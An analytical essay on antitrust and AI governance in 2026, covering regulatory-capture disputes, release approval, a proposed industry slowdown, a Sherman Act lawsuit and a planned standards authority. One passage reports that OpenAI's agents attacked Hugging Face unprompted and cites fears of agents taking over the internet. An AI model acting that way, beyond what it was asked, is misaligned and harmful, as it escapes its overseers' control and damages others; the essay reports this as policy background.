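Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, raised a similar objection in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a general-purpose model is a tool with countless uses, so no developer can guarantee that it will never cause harm. A government that demanded such a guarantee, he wrote, would have to keep complete models away from the public and leave them to a few large companies. He preferred to regulate harmful uses. Howard has since cofounded Answer.AI, a company that builds on existing models, so he now also has a commercial interest in access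 to them.

The licensing that Howard feared has not reached most open-weight models. Chinese companies publish very capable ones, and the White House reportedly plans to exempt cheaper models from its framework. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models.

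Access became unequal anyway, partly because of the companies' own choices. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 switched users to a less capable model when they used it to help build their own AI. Howard objected that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research and should let everyone else do so. Anthropic kept the restriction, which no law required, but agreed to tell users when it applied.

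### The argument between Sacks and Amodei

In August 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, publicly accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture by frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He said a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China, which would not adopt the same limits, moved ahead. His firm invests in technology start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules.

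The Washington Examiner's July 2026 opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* had made the case in more detail. Its author, Eric Miller, advises on technology and regulation in Washington and does not name his clients. He compared Amodei to a maker of branded drugs who designs an approval process too expensive for any maker of generics. Miller argued that only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork.

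Anthropic's proposal contradicts Miller's point about the start-up. A ten-person company would have no duties under it unless it earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research, and a company with that much money could afford a lawyer. Miller's argument that small firms depend on open-source models is stronger. If the proposed rules stopped a large developer from publishing its model's weights, they could hurt exempt start-ups, as SB 1047 could have.

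Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He also has a great deal at stake, since investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a post on X, Amodei pointed to the revenue threshold in SB 53 and to Anthropic's support for stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He said good rules would leave room for open-weight models but also address their risks.

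Under SB 53, companies with less than $500 million in revenue still have some light reporting duties if they train frontier models. He overstated the exemption when he called it complete, but his broader claim about the law holds.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, took Amodei's side. Kahn edits Fortune's AI coverage and has no obvious financial stake in the outcome. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though a sandwich shop there must follow food safety and labor rules. He conceded that large chains probably comply more easily, but argued that the public is still better off with the rules.

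The comparison with restaurants counters the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where only a few companies can afford to compete. Diners will hardly notice if a rule stops one restaurant in a hundred from opening. In the cement markets Ryan studied, which had about four producers each, the loss of a single competitor raised prices.

Neither side can settle the matter by exposing the other's motives. Whether Anthropic wants to exclude its rivals or sincerely fears accidents, the rule it proposes could ruin them or exempt most of them. The effect on competition depends on how much each firm would pay under the text. Suppose that evaluations and extra staff cost every covered company $20 million a year. A company at the $500 million threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by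 August, would pay 0.03%. The proposal could therefore give Anthropic an advantage over a company that had just crossed the threshold, but not over the start-ups in Miller's article.

### Who paid in June 2026

The government's restrictions in June hurt the leading developers, the opposite of what the capture theory predicts. Anthropic could not offer its two best models for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for a full launch. The restrictions also hurt their customers, who had to change models with almost no warning.

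Competitors had a chance to gain customers because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed on sale throughout. Some of Fable's users presumably moved to Anthropic's older models instead, and nobody has published figures on how many switched to another company. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 38% between May and August, with no sign of lasting harm.

Open-weight developers may benefit more over time. A foreign company that uses an American model now knows that the US government can cut off its access overnight, while a downloaded model keeps working. Kahn cites a report that the British government began assessing how much losing access to American models would cost, partly because of the Fable episode. RANE warned that the new controls could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. Neither is evidence that customers have switched yet.

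### If approval became routine

The effect of routine approval would depend mostly on which models need it. Amodei supports the approach the administration has reportedly chosen, which would require tests for frontier models, and for open-weight models only when they get close to the frontier. Such a rule would narrow the gap between leaders and followers, because the leaders would wait for clearance while the followers released freely. But a challenger that caught up would face the same wait, with fewer other products to sell in the meantime.

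The length of Sacks's queue would depend partly on the number of testers. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year with training runs within a factor of ten of the largest. If one team of testers needed 30 days for each model, it could clear about 12 a year, and the backlog would grow by two to four models a year. A second team would more than cover the shortfall, but if several models were finished in the same month, some could still have to wait. Congress could also set a deadline after which a developer may release a model even if testing is unfinished. American drug law had such a deadline until 1962, and small companies did badly after Congress removed it.

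A fixed compute threshold with no exemption for small firms would be much worse for entrants, because more of them will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Keeping the framework secret would also hurt them, because a large company that has seen it can prepare for the government's tests during training, while a newcomer has to guess and may need to make changes at the end. The AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing tends to end up protecting incumbents from competition and that standards should be based on industry practice instead.

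Early access could also distort competition among customers. If a large security company gets a new model 30 days before its smaller competitors because the government considers it a trusted partner, it can find and fix its clients' software flaws a month sooner. The smaller firms may then lose clients even if their staff are just as good.

### The four questions applied to federal control

So far, the leading developers and their customers have borne most of the burden of government control over releases. That would change if the government extended the approval process to smaller developers or expected every developer to match Anthropic's promises.

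There is no evidence yet that competition has fallen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had a clear lead before the June order. Longer reviews for newcomers than for the leaders would be a clearer sign of harm, as would an open-weight developer that stopped publishing its best models for fear of a refusal.

There is little reason to think the June directive favored better products. If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive removed a model with unusually strong safeguards and left several others on sale that could do the same thing. Switching to those models would not have made customers or anyone else safer.

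For the same reason, the withdrawal probably prevented little harm. Routine tests before approval might prevent more, but they would also have to make up for the delays they cause. If 15 models a year each waited 30 days, and each delay cost developers and customers $100 million, the yearly loss would be $1.5 billion. To justify that loss, the tests would have to cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by about 1.5 percentage points. The paperwork and audits under the state laws would have to cut it by only about 0.07 percentage points to justify their cost.

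## The AI companies' own standards body and the plan to slow down together

AI companies can also agree to restrict themselves without any law. Bork distrusted agreements between rivals far more than mergers or price cuts, and he wanted antitrust law to keep forbidding such agreements when they restrict output. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they favored slower development. Three of the companies were also planning a body to set safety standards for the industry.

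### Bork on agreements between rivals

Bork distinguished naked restraints from ancillary ones. A naked restraint only reduces competition, as when every cement maker in a region agrees to shut a kiln. An ancillary restraint makes a joint activity work better. One of his examples was a law firm, whose partners set fees together and divide the work when they could compete with one another. Clients get a service the lawyers could not easily provide separately, so nobody treats the firm as a cartel. Bork would have banned naked restraints without asking whether a particular one did some good, and allowed ancillary ones unless the participating firms together had too much of the market.

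He applied this rule as a judge in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986). Atlas, a national moving company, worked through local movers. It told them they could not remain its agents if they also carried interstate loads on their own account. Bork upheld the policy because, without it, the movers could use Atlas's name, equipment and training to win business for themselves, which would have discouraged Atlas from paying for those things. Atlas had only about 6% of the market, so it could not have raised prices by restricting output.

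Suppose three AI companies would each spend $30 million to build the same test for dangerous biological knowledge, but could build it once together for $40 million. They would save $50 million, and a rule that each must run the test before releasing a model would be ancillary to that work. An agreement not to train a larger model before July would be a naked restraint, because the companies would not be producing anything together. It might still prevent a serious accident, but most of that benefit would go to outsiders, whom Bork's measure does not count.

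### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On September 12 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

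His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek similar limits with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

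Their support came without a detailed agreement. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. He said pacing would mean choosing a speed for development, unlike a pause, in which development stops and later resumes. It could involve anything from a few extra weeks of tests to a cap on the size of training runs.

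Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. The delay and the internal limit raise little antitrust concern because Anthropic adopted them alone.

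### Why rivals might profit from slowing down

A joint slowdown could raise the companies' profits even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose two developers can each spend $10 billion to release a better model six months early. If only one does so, it takes customers worth $15 billion in profit from the other. If both do, neither gains customers from the other. The table shows each company's change in profit, in billions of dollars, compared with both waiting.

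| | B waits | B hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | A 0, B 0 | A −15, B +5 |
| A hurries | A +5, B −15 | A −10, B −10 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and each loses $10 billion. An agreement to wait would save them $20 billion in total. If customers would have gained $30 billion from getting the better models early, at unchanged prices, the agreement leaves the companies and their customers $10 billion worse off overall. Under the courts' standard, the loss would be the customers' full $30 billion.

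People who want safety cooperation describe the same problem. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites work by Amanda Askell and others on a "race to the bottom", in which every developer would prefer that all be careful but expects to gain by cutting corners itself. An agreement solves that problem the way a cartel solves the problem of price cuts. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is as good a reason to join for a greedy company as for a careful one.

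Anthropic might gain more from a slowdown than its rivals would, because a slowdown makes it harder for others to catch up with the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei wrote. Karpf doesn't think the public should trust the industry to restrain itself, even if Amodei is sincere.

### Whether an agreement to slow down would be legal

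Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most of them by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds, including most agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of the justification. The legal researcher Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to stop making and releasing products.

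Courts may not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

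Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not buyers. But a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' safety defense in *Professional Engineers*. No single bridge could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a judge who took that decision seriously would probably reply that Congress should decide whether the difference in scale justifies an exception.

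The legal risk also depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and found a way to reduce it. Felstead compares several ways to set this up:

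| Design | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | Highest, because it openly limits output |
| A law requires the pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

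The features that would make a private pause work also make it easier to prosecute. A company will pause only if it can verify that the others have paused and cheating has consequences. Written terms, notices and penalties provide that assurance, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

Four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* as a proposed class action in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which made subscriptions less valuable.

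The plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' public statements. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat these remarks as an offer and an acceptance. But Altman could also have meant that OpenAI would slow down on its own, which would need no waiver. No court had ruled on the claim when the September reports appeared.

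Similar evidence failed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The plaintiffs there accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive's public remark that competing in a neighbor's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons not to enter the others' territories. The AI executives have said much more in public about wanting to slow down together, so the *Buist* plaintiffs have stronger statements to quote. They still have to show that the companies made a deal, and that models then improved more slowly than they otherwise would have.

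A public offer can lead to legal action even if nobody accepts it. In 2010 the FTC settled a case against U-Haul, a truck rental company, over claims that it had invited a competitor to raise prices, partly through its chairman's remarks on a call with investors. The FTC relied on a statute that private plaintiffs cannot use, so the *Buist* plaintiffs need proof of an actual agreement.

Even a weak case can deter companies from cooperating. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less for a year. Each subscriber loses $12 and together they lose $120 million, which an antitrust court would triple to $360 million. State attorneys general can also sue, and Felstead notes that a friendly federal administration cannot stop them.

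### Where the protection for lobbying ends

The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They had little choice, because antitrust law has protected joint lobbying since 1961, when railroads defeated a lawsuit brought by truckers.

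The protection does not cover a boycott that companies use to pressure the government. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though the lawyers wanted a change in the law and many people thought they deserved the raise. AI companies that agreed to release nothing until Congress passed a safety law would face the same objection.

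Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to prop up gasoline prices by arguing that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court replied that even if officials had "winked at" such programs or tacitly approved them, that created no immunity. The White House's December announcement that AI companies would set minimum standards therefore doesn't protect whatever they agree on.

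### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an organization, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027.

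The standards body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. How it would enforce its standards is unsettled.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. So the lack of oversight isn't good evidence that the companies planned to escape it.

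The planners modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. That supervision matters in antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer's two firms and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held the Exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review such orders. An AI authority without a public supervisor would be in a similar position if it told its members or their customers to shun a developer.

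#### How a safety code kept out plastic conduit

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how rivals can misuse a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private group, publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. A company that made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, asked the association to add its product to the code. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

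The steel companies argued that this was lobbying, since so many governments copied the code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body and the steel companies had helped make its decision, rather than only advising it, in order to shut out a competitor. The jury's award of $3.8 million, before tripling, covered sales that the plastic company had lost because private buyers followed the code, but not sales lost because governments had made the code law.

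An AI standard that required classifiers could have the same effect as the electrical code, because it would exclude open-weight models even if independent tests showed that they were too weak to be dangerous. Even if no one could enforce the standard, it could hurt the developers of those models if hospitals or banks refused to buy uncertified models.

State law could increase the effect. If Illinois adopted the authority's standards for its audits, an excluded developer might be unable to recover damages for sales it lost through the state's decision. It would have a better claim for sales it lost because private buyers chose to follow the standard.

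#### Who would write the standards

Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, although the authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. That spares them some expense at first, but the founders might decide on the tests before the others have any say. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His company competes with them, but he raises the same question that mattered in *Allied Tube*, which is who writes the rules.

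A smaller problem is a possible conflict of interest in the choice of auditors. Beth Barnes, a reported candidate for scientific adviser, founded METR, a nonprofit that Amodei names as a possible embedded evaluator. If the authority certified evaluators, Barnes could be advising it on the work of METR or its competitors. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list, so this conflict may never arise.

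### Sharing information about threats

Companies can share facts about attacks and accidents without agreeing on what to sell. Felstead's 2025 paper lists several such projects, including reports of near misses and joint tests of one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In March of that year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced an agreement to share information.

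These projects look ancillary by Bork's test. A company that learns how a criminal bypassed a rival's safeguards can protect its own model sooner, and neither company has to delay a product. The risk is that engineers who discuss safety will also discuss prices or release dates. For example, if companies promise to report dangerous abilities before release, competitors could learn from those reports when a new model is coming.

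Sharing can also harm companies that are left out. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 organizations access to the company's Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors had the same chance. The group included CrowdStrike, a large security company, but no smaller security companies.

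Singh warns that the group's information sharing and its exclusion of others could both violate the Sherman Act. The exclusion seems more worrying, because telling a company about a flaw in its own software has little to do with prices. But if Anthropic alone chose the members, it would be hard to prove that they had agreed to keep anyone out. Singh recommends asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned project. The department used such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to quickly clear joint efforts to supply protective equipment.

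### Whether Congress should grant an exemption

Earlier in 2026, before Amodei published his essay, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies evidently could not rely on it by September, since Amodei still wanted government support. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection or was allowed under existing law.

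Felstead wants a narrow legal path for safety work and rejects a general exemption. His 2025 paper proposes laws modeled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. Their guidelines on cooperation between competitors applied until 2024, and the agencies began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. Guidance would help most with joint tests and threat reports, but less with a pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

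Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. They are right that much useful cooperation needs no exemption. But "ruse" doesn't fit a request to exempt an agreement to pause, because *Professional Engineers* gives a company's lawyers good reason to worry about such an agreement.

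An earlier antitrust exemption for universities shows how a narrow exemption can work. In 1994 Congress let universities agree on how to measure students' financial need, provided that they admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. The exemption expired in 2022, the same year that former students sued a group of universities, alleging that some had not met the condition. Most of the universities have since settled, for a total of more than $280 million. An AI exemption could also have a condition and an end date. Companies that used it to hide an ordinary cartel would then risk losing its protection.

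Others want the government to set the limits itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), which The New Republic published under the label "Regulatory Capture", Timothy Noah supports regulation but opposes leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asks the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that bank examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Amodei's voluntary evaluators cannot impose them.

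A law would also bind companies that refused to join a private agreement. Felstead considered a law requiring companies to stop at defined danger levels the cleanest solution, though he did not expect one soon. The companies could still lobby for a law that suited them, but legislators would have to vote on it in public and could change it later.

### Rules that would limit exclusion

The safeguards should depend on what the companies do together:

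| Activity | Main danger to competition | Useful safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing threats and incidents | Rivals learn one another's plans, or outsiders get warnings late | Share only technical facts, and warn affected outsiders at the same time |
| Setting test standards | Members write tests that suit their own products | Open membership, outside votes, published criteria and appeals |
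| Agreeing to delay | Customers wait longer, and the leaders keep their lead | A public decision, a stated danger and an end date |

Open membership would let Cohere or an open-weight developer argue against a bad test before the authority adopted it. But the steel companies in *Allied Tube* used open membership to pack the meeting, so the authority should also limit the votes any one group can cast. Three founders on a board of five could outvote everyone else, but on a board of nine they would need support from developers, customers or independent experts.

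Membership fees could exclude small firms too. Suppose the authority costs $100 million a year and has five members, four with $20 billion in revenue and one with $500 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $20 million, which is 4% of the smallest member's revenue and 0.1% of each larger member's. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the smallest pays about $620,000, but the largest members would provide nearly all the money and could threaten to leave.

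Published criteria would make it harder to reject a competitor for a hidden reason. The tests should measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, without requiring any particular company's methods. An excluded developer should get written reasons and an appeal to someone who does not work for its rivals. A public agency could hear these appeals, as the SEC does for brokers.

Congress has already given standards bodies a reason to adopt such procedures. Under a 2004 law, courts apply the rule of reason to the standards work of a body that is open and balanced and offers appeals. If the body notifies the antitrust agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses from it instead of three times as much. The law protects the body but not the companies that take part, so it would not protect OpenAI or Google if they packed a vote.

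### The four questions applied to the companies' plans

A joint delay would mainly hurt customers, who would wait longer for better models. It would also hurt developers somewhat, but they would save money by not racing. The founders of a standards body would pay most of its bills, while outsiders would risk failing a test they had no part in writing.

It is too early to say whether competition has fallen. The authority had not started as of the September reports, and Anthropic's six-week delay was its own decision. Better evidence of harm would be several companies postponing releases on the same terms, or customers dropping a good model because it lacked the authority's certificate.

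Competition from outsiders would limit the harm, because customers who disliked the slowdown could switch to Meta or a Chinese open-weight model. But it would also limit the gain in safety. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. An agreement covering every capable developer would improve safety the most, but would also harm customers the most if the companies abused it.

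A slowdown would protect the companies that were ahead when it began, whether or not they were more efficient. A challenger with a cheaper way to train models would have to slow down with everyone else. So would a careless company, which might be less efficient once all costs are counted. A pause that stopped only models that had failed a published test would distinguish between the challenger and the careless company better than a limit on everyone's speed.

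Whether the benefit would justify the loss depends on what the companies did with the extra time. In the example with two developers, a six-month delay cost buyers and sellers $10 billion. To justify that loss, the delay would have to cut the chance of a $300 billion accident by about 3.3 percentage points. The courts' standard counts the customers' whole $30 billion loss, so under that standard the cut would have to be 10 points.
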